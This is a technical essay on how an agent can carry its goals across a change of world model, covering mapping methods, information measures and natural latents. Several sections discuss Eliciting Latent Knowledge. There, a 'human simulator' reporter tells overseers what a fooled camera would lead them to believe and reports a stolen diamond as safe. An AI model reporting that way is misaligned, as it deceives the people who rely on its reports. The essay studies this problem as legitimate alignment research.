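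Linear maps can also produce false correspondences. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. A direction in the model's internal space controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine this direction with the neuron by projecting onto a line at 45 degrees to both. Swapping the value along this line between two sentences then changes the verb according to the subject's gender, so the model wrongly appears to follow a rule that "woman" takes a plural verb. In real models, the standard search method found spurious features of this kind in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. These maps are simple, so a limit on complexity wouldn't exclude them.

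### When the shortest map is the wrong one

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, considered choosing a map by its length. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its owners want to add a reporter, a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter only on cases that people understand well enough to answer the questions correctly.

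At least two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator computes each human concept from the AI's internal state. For example, if the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond by searching those points. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the AI's planned actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief replaces the diamond and fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

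Both reporters are bridges from the AI's model to the human one. The human simulator also satisfies the requirement that the old model predict the right observations, because it chooses old states to fit what the camera shows. An agent that used it to carry over the goal of protecting the diamond would assign full utility to a theft if the video convincingly showed the diamond still in place.

The human simulator is long because it has to contain the whole human model and a method for reasoning with it. Christiano and colleagues point out that its length doesn't depend on the size of the AI's model, while the direct translator may grow with it. If the AI represents the world in terms of fields, a direct translator that counts the people in a room has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to bodies. With enough such layers, the human simulator becomes the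 shorter program, and choosing the shorter program then favours it over the direct translator.

Measuring the map by K(φ|O0,O1) makes this problem worse because the human model is now part of the input. The human simulator needs only a short program that takes the predicted observations from O1 and runs the reasoning of O0 on them. The direct translator is not guaranteed to have a short program unless a simple test identifies it. A two-part code doesn't help if the record contains only cases that people judged correctly, because neither reporter needs corrections on those cases.

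Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, which resembles checking that a bridge retains the distinctions between old states. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary more without being any more accurate.

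Researchers still use the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying reliability, telling it how reliable each one is, and then asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond the evaluators it was trained with.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback alone can't guarantee that an AI reports its own beliefs. A training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour may instead produce one that gives the answers its evaluators would accept, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that each question names a variable in a causal model of the environment, so the problem remains even when nobody has to translate between two sets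 of concepts. The theorem doesn't cover a penalty on the length of a bridge, because the penalty depends on the program as well as its answers. But such a penalty still faces the 2021 objection that the direct translator may be the longer program.

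## What the reverse direction says about the transferred utility

An agent can compute U∘φ without turning an old state into a new one, but U∘φ gives the same utility to every new state in a cell, which the agent may not want. Suppose an agent that values being as far right as possible learns that its rightmost square contains 1,024 positions. It might now care which of them it occupies. The best reason to look at the refinement cost K(new|old) is that it measures how much detail of this kind the new model adds.

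### Fitting a map in each direction

De Blanc's method for choosing φ uses both directions. It starts from three requirements. The choice should depend on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning one is a relabelling of the other, φ should be that relabelling. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to a relabelling. A relabelling can be undone, so de Blanc fits a second map from old states to new ones alongside φ and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.

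The maps φ and φ⁻¹ are tables of probabilities. Each column of φ gives the probabilities that a new state counts as each of the old states, and each column of φ⁻¹ does the same for an old state and the new ones. T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are again the transition matrices for action x, and A₀ and A₁ give the probability of each observation in each state.

De Blanc wants each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in O1 using O0, the agent translates the new state into an old one, applies the action there and translates the result back. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ carries out these steps from right to left, so it should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Observations don't need translating back because both models use the same sensors, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀. The agent picks the pair of maps that minimises

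Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the observation terms. These products are generally undefined because the rows of A₀ and A₁ correspond to observations rather than states, so the version above follows the paper's prose instead.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns. For two distributions p and q, it is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes of p with a code designed for q. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it a probability of 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. If q gives it zero probability, the divergence is infinite. In an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper uses this measure, which isn't symmetric. De Blanc always takes a model's own matrix as the truth and the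 translated one as the approximation, which is a sensible convention for predictions. The criterion is symmetric between the models only because it adds the terms for both.

In the subdivided corridor, this criterion penalizes detail. Suppose the agent sees only whether it is in an end square, and the natural bridge is used with a φ⁻¹ that spreads each square's probability evenly over its 1,024 positions. Three of the four parts of the total are then zero. In the other part, the correct position has a probability of only 1/1,024 after the round trip, which adds 10 bits for each of 4,096 positions and each of two actions. An exact bridge therefore has a total error of 81,920 bits, all of it from refinement, and no other choice of φ⁻¹ would reduce it.

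### Five squares in place of four

For the corridor that turns out to have five squares, de Blanc's program searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the error. The best of its 10 runs produced this φ, with a column for each new square:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
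| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and this φ⁻¹, with a column for each old square:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These figures give a total error of about 9.9 bits. About 7.6 bits come from using the old model to simulate the new model's transitions, and about 2.3 come from using the new model to simulate the old model's. The observation terms are close to zero.

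De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is more accurate for the old states than for the new ones. An old middle square comes back as itself about 85% of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time and its neighbours 72%. (One entry in the printed product φφ⁻¹, 0.137, must be a mistake, since it makes a column add up to more than 1. Multiplying the matrices gives 0.001.)

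Better maps couldn't remove this difference. The probabilities of a correct return, added over all states, have the same total in both models because the diagonals of φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ have the same sum. That total can't exceed the number of old states, so on average a new state returns correctly at most 4/5 of the time here and at most 1/1,024 of the time in the subdivided corridor.

We can also express the two directions in bits using conditional entropy, H(a|b), the average number of bits needed to specify a once b is known. Suppose that the five new squares are equally likely and that φ splits the middle one evenly. Only the middle square, which has probability 1/5, leaves the old state uncertain, and it does so by 1 bit, so H(old|new) is 0.2 bits. In the other direction, only the two old middle squares leave the new state uncertain, and their combined probability is 0.6. Given either one,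 the new state is the middle square with probability 1/3 and its neighbour with probability 2/3, an uncertainty of 0.918 bits. H(new|old) is therefore about 0.55 bits.

Neither number affects the original goal, since only the right end has value. The agent can't tell which old square the new middle one corresponds to, but both candidates are worth 0. If the goal had been to stand in the second square, the new second square would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and the same 0.2 bits would matter. De Blanc thinks the right end is the natural answer, but allows that, less plausibly, the agent might stand one step short of it because the corridor is longer than it thought. The bit counts don't determine which reading is right.

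### What the second map protects against

The strongest case for a reverse term comes from research on causal models. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) start with a detailed model and look for both a coarser model and a map to it. The usual requirement is that intervening and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then intervening. A coarse model with a single state meets this requirement perfectly, so they add a penalty for information loss, i, to the consistency error, e, and minimise e + λi, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate i, they map the coarse model back to the detailed one, spreading each coarse state's probability evenly over the detailed states that map to it, and measure how far the result is from the original distribution.

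In the paper's own example, the detailed model contains stress, smoking and cancer, and the coarse one contains only smoking and cancer. The obvious map has e = 0 and i = 0.44. A map that swaps smokers with non-smokers and cancer with its absence has e = 0.22 and i = 0.31, so it scores better when λ is above about 1.7. An agent that used this map to transfer the goal of avoiding cancer would try to cause cancer. The model with a single state has e = 0 and i = 0.37, so it beats the obvious map for any positive λ, although the penalty was supposed to exclude it.

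The smoking rate is 24% in the detailed model and 80% in the coarse one, and i counts this mismatch as lost information. If the coarse model's rate were 20%, the obvious map's loss would fall to 0.24. A reverse term can therefore penalize a correct map because the two models disagree about how common something is. An agent changing its world model should expect such disagreements. It also has less need for the penalty, because its old model is fixed and it can't replace that model with one that has a single state. It only has to check that φ doesn't send everything to one old state.

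A later paper by the same three researchers, *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, separates the one-way condition from the round trips. Two of its four measures have the same form as de Blanc's transition terms but measure distance differently. It proves that the round trip starting in the detailed model never has a smaller error than the one-way condition, and that the round trip starting in the coarse model never has a larger one. Only the one-way error is always zero for a model with a single state.

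It also tests which measure is better to minimise, using simulated data on smoking and health. Fitting one way works better if the task needs only a coarse health index. The two models then gave probabilities of 60.7% and 60.0% for non-smokers and 79.7% each for smokers, whereas fitting the round trip left gaps of 8.5 and 11.8 percentage points. Fitting the round trip came closer when the task was to translate the index back into the detailed model and predict car accidents. The true probabilities were 67.9% and 76.6%. The map fitted to the round trip predicted 42.7% and 68.0%, and the one fitted one way predicted 25.6% and 34.1%.

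Evaluating U∘φ is like the first task, since the agent never has to translate from the old model back to the new one. Most work on causal abstraction makes the same choice, and *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) calls one-way consistency a typical requirement. An agent that planned in its old model and acted in its new one would face the second task, so it should count both directions.

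### A staircase where a slope seems intended

Colthurst (2013) accepts that U∘φ is well defined but doubts that it is what the agent wants. Suppose the old model has ten states in a line, numbered 0 to 9, and each state's utility is its number. The new model has 100 states, numbered 0 to 99, and φ maps state y to y/10 rounded down. U∘φ is then a step function that stays at 8 from state 80 to state 89 and jumps to 9 at state 90. But the agent's goal seems to have been to get to one end of the line, and a smooth function such as y/10 expresses that better.

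The two functions can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent at position 89 can either stay there or take a gamble that moves it to 80 or 90 with equal probability. Under the staircase, staying is worth 8 and the gamble 8.5, so the agent gambles. Under y/10, staying is worth 8.9 and the gamble 8.5, so it stays. Once the agent reaches position 90, going further adds no utility under the staircase.

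Colthurst proposes choosing the new utility function by a prior over utility functions, with the constraint that its average over each cell equals the old utility of that cell. The function y/10 doesn't meet this constraint because its average over every cell is 0.45 too high. Over positions 80 to 89, for example, it averages 8.45 instead of 8. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing the agent's preferences, since adding a constant to a utility function never changes them.

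The only reader who replied pointed out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so U∘φ need not have steps. If position 85 counts as old state 8 or 9 with equal probability, its utility is 8.5. In de Blanc's result for the five squares, old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would likewise give new utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

This reply is right about the steps, but no bridge, stochastic or not, can both satisfy Colthurst's averaging constraint and distinguish between positions in the best cell. A stochastic bridge averages old utilities, so no new state can be worth more than the best old one, which is worth 9. The constraint requires the positions in the best cell to average 9, so if any were worth less, another would have to be worth more. A bridge can give position y a utility of y/11, which runs from 0 to 9 and produces the same preferences as y/10, but the best cell then averages only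 about 8.6.

Smoothing also increases the information needed to recover the old state from the new position. With the staircase, the new position determines the old state, so H(old|new) is 0. If the bridge instead mixes neighbouring old states to give y/11, H(old|new) is about 0.7 bits per position. An agent that chose its bridge only by minimizing H(old|new) would therefore pick the staircase, even if it had always wanted to reach the end of the line.

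Colthurst's smaller objection is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ at all, because evidence strong enough to make it change its model will usually suggest how the models correspond. Special relativity, for example, changed the range of possible velocities and also explained how to combine them. Such a correspondence would settle which cell each position belongs to, but the steps would remain.

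### How much room there is inside a cell

K(new|old) limits how many choices U∘φ leaves open. If it is at most r bits for every new state in a cell, the cell contains fewer than 2^(r+1) states, because there are fewer than 2^(r+1) programs that short. If every cell contains one state, Colthurst's constraint forces the new utility function to be U∘φ. In the subdivided corridor, there are 4,096 utilities to choose and the constraint fixes only four averages, which leaves 4,092 degrees of freedom.

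But the number of open choices is a poor guide to how much they matter. A cell with two states has a refinement cost of about 1 bit, yet if its old utility is 0, the two states could be worth 1,000 and −1,000. A cell with 2^10,000 states has a refinement cost of about 10,000 bits, but its states may differ only in how some dust is arranged. Limits on the utility scale can also leave no choices open. If utilities must lie between 0 and 1 and the rightmost square was worth 1, every position in it must be worth 1, since otherwise the average would be too low. Every position in the other squares must be worth 0, since otherwise their average would be too high. The original corridor goal then has only one extension, despite a refinement cost of 10 bits per position.

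Where several utility functions are possible, the agent needs another basis for choosing between them. Colthurst suggests building in preferences about utility functions, such as a preference for smooth, symmetric or simple ones. These preferences give different answers in the two corridors. In the subdivided corridor, a move never changes the agent's place within a square, so shuffling the 1,024 places in the same way in every square doesn't affect any prediction. A utility function that respects this symmetry is constant within each square, and the averaging constraint then makes it U∘φ. On Colthurst's line, if the agent can step from each position to the next, a preference for smoothness favours the slope. The bits needed for the refinements (10, and about 3.3 per position) don't explain this difference.

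Decision analysts face the same problem when they split an option or an outcome into finer ones. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) gives the example of splitting "Rain" into "Downpour" and "Drizzle". The analyst has to ask the decision-maker for new utilities, because the old utility of rain doesn't determine them.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) places a weaker constraint on the new values than Colthurst does. The probability-weighted average of an option's refined values must equal its current value only in expectation, so the agent may find after reflection that the average has gone up or down. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility if the agent thinks the refined options might differ in value. In their example, an arborist and a baker both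 claim a rare orange. When the two split "divide the orange" into finer options, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each had assigned the old value of "divide the orange" to every way of dividing it, as U∘φ does, they would have had no reason to prefer the division that suits them both.

Sometimes the disagreement is about where the cell ends. *Ontology identification* imagines an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and argues that redefining the old term decides a question of value. Distinguishing the isotopes takes very little extra description, but it could determine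 what the agent does with a lot of matter.

### Four ways a model can change

Each of the two conditional complexities can be low or high, which gives four cases. "Low" and "high" are relative to the complexity of the description being produced, and both complexities are for typical matching records.

| Change | Recovery cost | Refinement cost | Effect on the old utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Low | Low | U∘φ copies it exactly |
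| Refinement | Low | High | U∘φ treats every state in a cell alike |
| Loss of distinctions | High | Low | Old states with different utilities merge |
| Replacement | High | High | New states say little about old ones |

Relabelling is the easy case. If the new model only numbers the squares from the other end, φ changes the numbers back and nothing is left to decide. Even then, the agent doesn't need a reversible program, which can be as long as the programs for the two directions combined.

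The recovery cost is low for both relabelling and refinement. Only the refinement cost distinguishes them, which is its main use to an agent. A high refinement cost is a sign that U∘φ has made the agent indifferent between states its old model didn't distinguish, and the agent may want to check whether it should be indifferent.

In the third case, the new model leaves out something the old one recorded. Suppose the agent wants to be in a red room and its new model omits the colours. If half the rooms were red, each room now has a utility of 1/2 and the agent has no reason to enter any of them. The low refinement cost means a short program can compute the new description from the old one, so if the colours are real, the agent could keep its old model and go on tracking them. The loss is harmless when the merged states had the same utility.

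Replacement is the hardest case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes ontological crises as cases where the things an agent values turn out not to be part of a better model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the specification of a goal, such as that John Smith be healthy, may not match any variable in the agent's learned model. If the new state carries no information about the old one, a calibrated probabilistic bridge gives every new state the same distribution over old states, so U∘φ is constant. A deterministic bridge would give the agent definite but arbitrary preferences.

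An agent that refuses to change its model in this situation may do something stranger. *Ontology identification* considers a diamond-maximiser that can only imagine universes made of classical atoms. To explain quantum experiments, it has to suppose that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics, and it then tries to make more diamond in the universe that contains the computer.

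A change of model can be a refinement even if the new model doesn't contain the old terms. Nuclear physics has no indivisible carbon atoms, but a short rule picks out nuclei with six protons. The same may be true of de Blanc's temperature agent, if a reasonably short program can compute a temperature from a quantum state.

### Two-way encodings of whole universes

Vanessa Kosoy, posting as Squark, carries a utility function between universes using maps that lose no information in either direction. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* starts with an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent wants to maximize the number of gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. To let it evaluate any universe, Kosoy represents each universe as an infinite binary sequence. A bijection f pairs every history of the grid, including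 histories that break the rules, with one sequence. To evaluate a sequence, the agent decodes it with f⁻¹, counts the gliders among the cells that obey the rules, and applies a penalty for cells that don't.

The bijection ensures that every universe has a utility, but it doesn't identify gliders in a universe with different physics. A sequence that describes our universe would normally decode into a history that breaks the Game of Life's rules in many places. When a reader asked how the agent would recognise a Game of Life running on somebody's computer, Kosoy answered with two programs. One generates a description of our universe, and the other, h, extracts the computer's cell values from it in the format that f uses. The agent gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs, so if h is short, the extracted history gets a lot of weight. h is a coarse-graining that discards almost everything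 in the description of the universe, and its length measures how much information is needed to recover the cell values from that description. The agent never has to reconstruct the universe from the cell values.

*The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015) makes this step explicit. The agent takes the universes its physical theory predicts, runs a set of fast translation programs on them, and adds up the resulting utilities, giving longer programs less weight. If the theory and the goal describe the Game of Life in different encodings, the program that converts one to the other dominates the sum. So the agent doesn't have to choose a single bridge, but a wrong map that is as short as the right one also contributes to the sum. The penalty for broken rules partly serves as a dynamics test. For example, it would count against the map that reads the third and fourth bits of a corridor position.

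Readers of the first post worried that the result depends on f. Kosoy shows that replacing f with another bijection g changes the probabilities by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of f∘g⁻¹. One reader suggested that someone could design f to make the agent behave in a silly way. Kosoy replied that a bijection can't lose or create information, and that a silly f would need about as many bits as a universal computer designed to have the same effect.

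The reader's answer was that a factor of 2^K (about a million for K = 20) does little harm in prediction, because evidence corrects the agent after at most K errors, but no evidence corrects a utility function. This seems a serious problem for relying on two-way maps, because a map can preserve all the information about a history without preserving its value. For example, the map that reverses the order of the squares in the corridor is also a bijection.

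## When one-way translation between models can be guaranteed

So far the agent has had to find a bridge and then test it. It might also want to know whether its goal will survive a change of model before it knows anything about what the new model will contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that this can be guaranteed for some concepts. If two models make the same predictions and meet certain conditions, a concept from one must be a function of the hidden variables in the other, whatever those variables are. The guarantee holds in only one direction, which is the one a bridge needs.

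### From strings to random variables

The theorem is about random variables, so it uses entropy instead of Kolmogorov complexity. The conditional entropy H(old|new) corresponds to K(old|new), the length of the shortest program that recovers the old state from the new one. For any given new state, the shortest programs for the old states form a self-delimiting code, and no such code has an average length below the entropy, so the average of K(old|new) is at least H(old|new). It can't be much larger, because a program can contain the joint distribution and use it to build a nearly optimal code. This adds only a constant to the program's length, which depends on how complex the distribution is.

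Most of the earlier results carry over, and some become cleaner. The two directions still differ, and the triangle inequality still holds in each. The identity that links them loses its logarithmic term:

H(new|old) − H(old|new) = H(new) − H(old).

If all positions in the subdivided corridor are equally likely, H(old|new) is exactly 0 and H(new|old) is exactly 10 bits, so we no longer need 1,000 corridors to make the constants negligible.

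But entropy ignores the length of the map. H(old|new) is 0 whenever the old state is any function of the new one, so it is 0 for all 2^8,192 maps from positions to squares, including the patternless ones. Entropy also ignores states with zero probability, where the map may be undefined. A theorem about entropy can therefore show that a bridge exists without showing whether the agent could write it down.

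### Mediators and redundant variables

Suppose Alice has the old model and Bob has the new one. Both models give the same joint distribution over two observable quantities, X1 and X2, such as measurements from two different places. But they may explain the observations using different hidden variables, A in Alice's model and B in Bob's. The bridge has to compute A from B.

A hidden variable mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given its value. For example, the rolls of a biased die are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both A and B are mediators, so each agent's variable fully explains why the observables are correlated.

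A variable is redundant if each observable alone determines it, meaning that there are functions f1 and f2 for which f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal the variable. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch is enough to identify the colour. A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant.

Adding two sensors to the subdivided corridor gives an exact example. Both report the agent's square. One also reports the first five of the ten bits that give the place inside the square, and the other reports the last five. The square is a natural latent, because either sensor reveals it and the rest of their reports are independent given the square. The full position is a mediator but isn't redundant, since neither sensor reports all 12 bits. The third and fourth bits of the position, which gave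 a wrong bridge earlier, aren't redundant either, because only one sensor reports them.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, all the information that X1 and X2 share has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant variable consists entirely of shared information.

The exact case has a short proof. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, and fix a value of M. X1 and X2 are now independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But they are always equal, since both are R. Suppose R takes some value r with probability p. Then f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal r with probability p, because they are the same variable, and with probability p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value once M is fixed, so R is a function of M.

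The theorem also tolerates errors. Suppose that X1 and X2 still share ε bits of information given M, and that specifying R takes δ1 bits given X1 and δ2 bits given X2. Then

H(R|M) ≤ ε + δ1 + δ2.

This holds because H(R|M) is the sum of I(R;X1|M), the information that X1 adds about R, and H(R|X1,M), the uncertainty that remains. The remaining uncertainty is at most δ1. I(R;X1|M) can't exceed the information that R and X2 together give about X1, which is I(X2;X1|M) + I(R;X1|X2,M). The first term is ε and the second is at most δ2.

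Every step of this argument has a counterpart for Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic term, so the result also applies to individual strings. If short programs can compute the old description from either of two records, and the new description accounts for nearly everything the records share, then K(old|new) is small.

### What Alice can guarantee

If Alice's variable A is redundant, Bob's variable B determines it, because B is a mediator. H(A|B) is therefore 0 for every possible model of Bob's that meets the assumptions. To check this, all Alice needs to know about Bob's model is that it will predict X1 and X2 as hers does and explain their correlation.

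Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other variable has this guarantee. X1 is a mediator, since once X1 is fixed, X2 has nothing left to correlate with. Bob is free to choose an unhelpful model, so he could use X1 as his hidden variable, and the guarantee would then require A to be a function of X1. He could also use X2, so A must be a function of X2 too. This makes A redundant, and since A is a mediator by assumption, it is a natural latent.

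The proof of the guarantee doesn't use the assumption that A is a mediator. So the concept an agent's utility depends on only has to be redundant, and doesn't have to explain why the observables are correlated.

If Alice's variable A is a mediator, it determines any redundant variable of Bob's, which helps with translating in the opposite direction. When A and Bob's variable B are both natural latents, each is a function of the other, so the new variable is only a relabelling of the old one. When they aren't both natural latents, B may contain much more than A. In the corridor with two sensors, B could be the full position.

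The guarantee needed for U∘φ depends on a property of the old concept, which the agent can test before it changes its model. The guarantee for the reverse direction also depends on the new variable, which the agent can't test yet.

The theorem also gives an explicit way to translate a value b of Bob's variable. We use his model to generate any value of X1 that is possible given b, then apply Alice's function f1. By the proof above, every possible X1 gives the same answer. A short program can do this given both models, so K(φ|O0,O1) is small, which entropy alone couldn't guarantee. The observations also determine which labels correspond. A map that reverses the order of the squares fails because a sensor report from the rightmost square has to translate to the rightmost square.

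But this bridge works like the human simulator, the reporter that predicts a video and then infers what a person would believe after watching it. Suppose X1 and X2 are videos from two cameras pointed at the diamond. If nothing can fool the cameras, either video determines whether the diamond is there, so its presence is redundant and the bridge is correct. If a thief can fool both, neither video determines this, so the theorem doesn't apply to the diamond's presence, which is what the owners care about. It applies instead to whether the videos show a diamond.

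The agent can avoid this only if X1 and X2 are parts of the world that the goal is about, not just the agent's inputs. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it.

### Temperature and coin flips

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example of an approximate natural latent. For two chunks of the gas that are not too close together, either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is nearly redundant. Because the atoms move chaotically, the detailed states of the chunks are also nearly independent given the temperature.

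De Blanc's agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Suppose, as a rough example, that each chunk contains 10^18 atoms of a simple gas at about 300 kelvin, occupying about 40 cubic millimetres at ordinary pressure. The energy of the atoms in one chunk gives the temperature with a typical error of a quarter of a millionth of a degree. If the goal depends only on the temperature rounded to the nearest hundredth of a degree, the estimates from the two chunks differ only when the temperature is very close to a rounding boundary. Given one chunk, the rounded estimate from the other has an entropy of about 0.0001 bits. Any new model that explains the whole correlation between the chunks must therefore determine the rounded temperature to within about 0.0001 bits, whether or not the model includes atoms.

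The reverse direction is much worse. The two chunks also agree on several further digits of the temperature, about 13 bits of information, so the rounded temperature isn't a mediator. If Bob's variable is the exact temperature, Alice can't recover those digits from hers. She could keep more digits, but the last ones would differ between the chunks, so they wouldn't be redundant. The missing digits don't affect a goal that uses only hundredths of a degree.

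The two models must make the same predictions about the observables, so the agent would need to choose observables that both models describe, such as the readings of two thermometers. The positions of classical atoms wouldn't work, because a quantum model has no classical atoms. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models' other predictions to differ, which is important because an agent usually changes its model when the old one has made a wrong prediction somewhere.

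Wentworth and Lorell also give an example in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, computes the median, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median is in effect the more common side. Before the first flip, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is a mediator because the flips are independent given its value. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

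Wentworth and Lorell's general bound guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the larger of the two redundancy errors twice, although the error for the first batch is 0. Tracking the errors separately, as in the inequality above, reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. Under a normal approximation, the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. If the old goal depends on which side was more common and the new model contains only the bias, the agent can guess the side from whether the bias is above or below 1/2. This guess will be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

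However, the median gives little information about the bias. If we round the bias to one of 1,024 equal intervals, it contains 10 bits, and the median provides slightly less than one of them. So H(old|new) is about 0.04 bits and H(new|old) is a little over 9.

These errors are averages over the situations that both models expect, and an agent that acts on its goal may change which situations occur. If it could set the bias of the coin to exactly 1/2, it would face almost a full bit of uncertainty about the median instead of 0.04 bits. An entropy of 0.001 bits can look like a perfect translation, but it allows a two-valued concept to be mistranslated in about one in 15,000 cases. An agent that searches for states with a high transferred utility might well find those cases.

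### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the two observables are independent given that shared value. Suppose X1 and X2 are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. All four combinations are possible, so only a constant function of X1 can always equal a function of X2. But X1 and X2 have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, so they aren't independent given a constant, and no exact natural latent exists.

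Two objects can also share a lot of information without having a natural latent. The random point and line in the earlier example share about n bits, but they don't have even an approximate natural latent, because no long string is easy to compute from both.

A looser definition of a natural latent requires only that each of the three variables, X1, X2 and the latent, mediates between the other two. This condition is easier to test in data and allows the latent to be partly random. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* states that whenever such a latent exists, a strict natural latent exists too, with errors of a comparable size. The original proof had an invalid step, but a new proof followed in August 2026. An agent that finds a partly random latent of this kind can therefore look for a strict one to replace it.

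Even when a natural latent exists, it may not be the concept the agent cares about. Suppose the agent wanders at random in the subdivided corridor, and let X1 be its position now and X2 its position 100 moves later. Moving never changes its place within a square, so that place is the same at both times, while the squares themselves are almost independent. The natural latent is therefore the ten bits that the old model left out, and the two bits that the old goal depends on aren't redundant. With the two sensors, the result was the opposite. Which concepts have the guarantee depends on the choice of observables, and the theorem doesn't require that choice to reflect the agent's values.

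The assumption that both models make the same predictions is also fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example with a channel that transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, so the output is independent of the input. Each assigns a probability of 2^(−50) to the other's view. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction.

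The message is a natural latent for Alice, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, who thinks the two ends share nothing, an empty variable is a natural latent with a similarly tiny error. The two latents differ by a million bits. Suppose Alice has the old model, Bob has the new one, and Alice's goal concerns the message that both ends share. Bob's latent has no information about that message, so H(old|new) is a million bits. If Bob had the old model and Alice the new one, H(old|new) would be zero, but only because the old latent would be empty.

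The post partly repairs this by building the latent by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. The two agents' latents still contain very different amounts of information, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. The post also gives a general bound, which weakens as the number of observables grows. One reader questioned whether the original behaviour was a fault, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change which concepts a scientist uses. That seems fair for a scientist, but an agent that wants to keep its old goal must still decide what to do when one experiment removes the concept.

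### Several concepts at once

A natural latent has to be readable from every observable, which is too strict for a world with many separate things. For example, if two sealed containers of gas have unrelated temperatures and we take two chunks from each, no natural latent exists across all four chunks. Only a constant is readable from every chunk, and a constant doesn't explain why chunks from the same container are correlated. But each temperature is still a good concept for its own container.

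Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such cases. It divides a description of the observations into pieces, each with a label that lists the observations it helps to reconstruct. For the gas, one temperature's label would list the first two chunks, and the other's would list the last two. To answer a question about some of the observations, we have to read every piece whose label includes any of them. The score for that question is the number of bits we read, and a good condensation has a low score for every question.

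When we read a piece, we already have the pieces with broader labels, so the score counts only the information that those pieces don't supply. The score is at least the joint entropy of the observations in the question, and a perfect condensation reaches this limit for every question.

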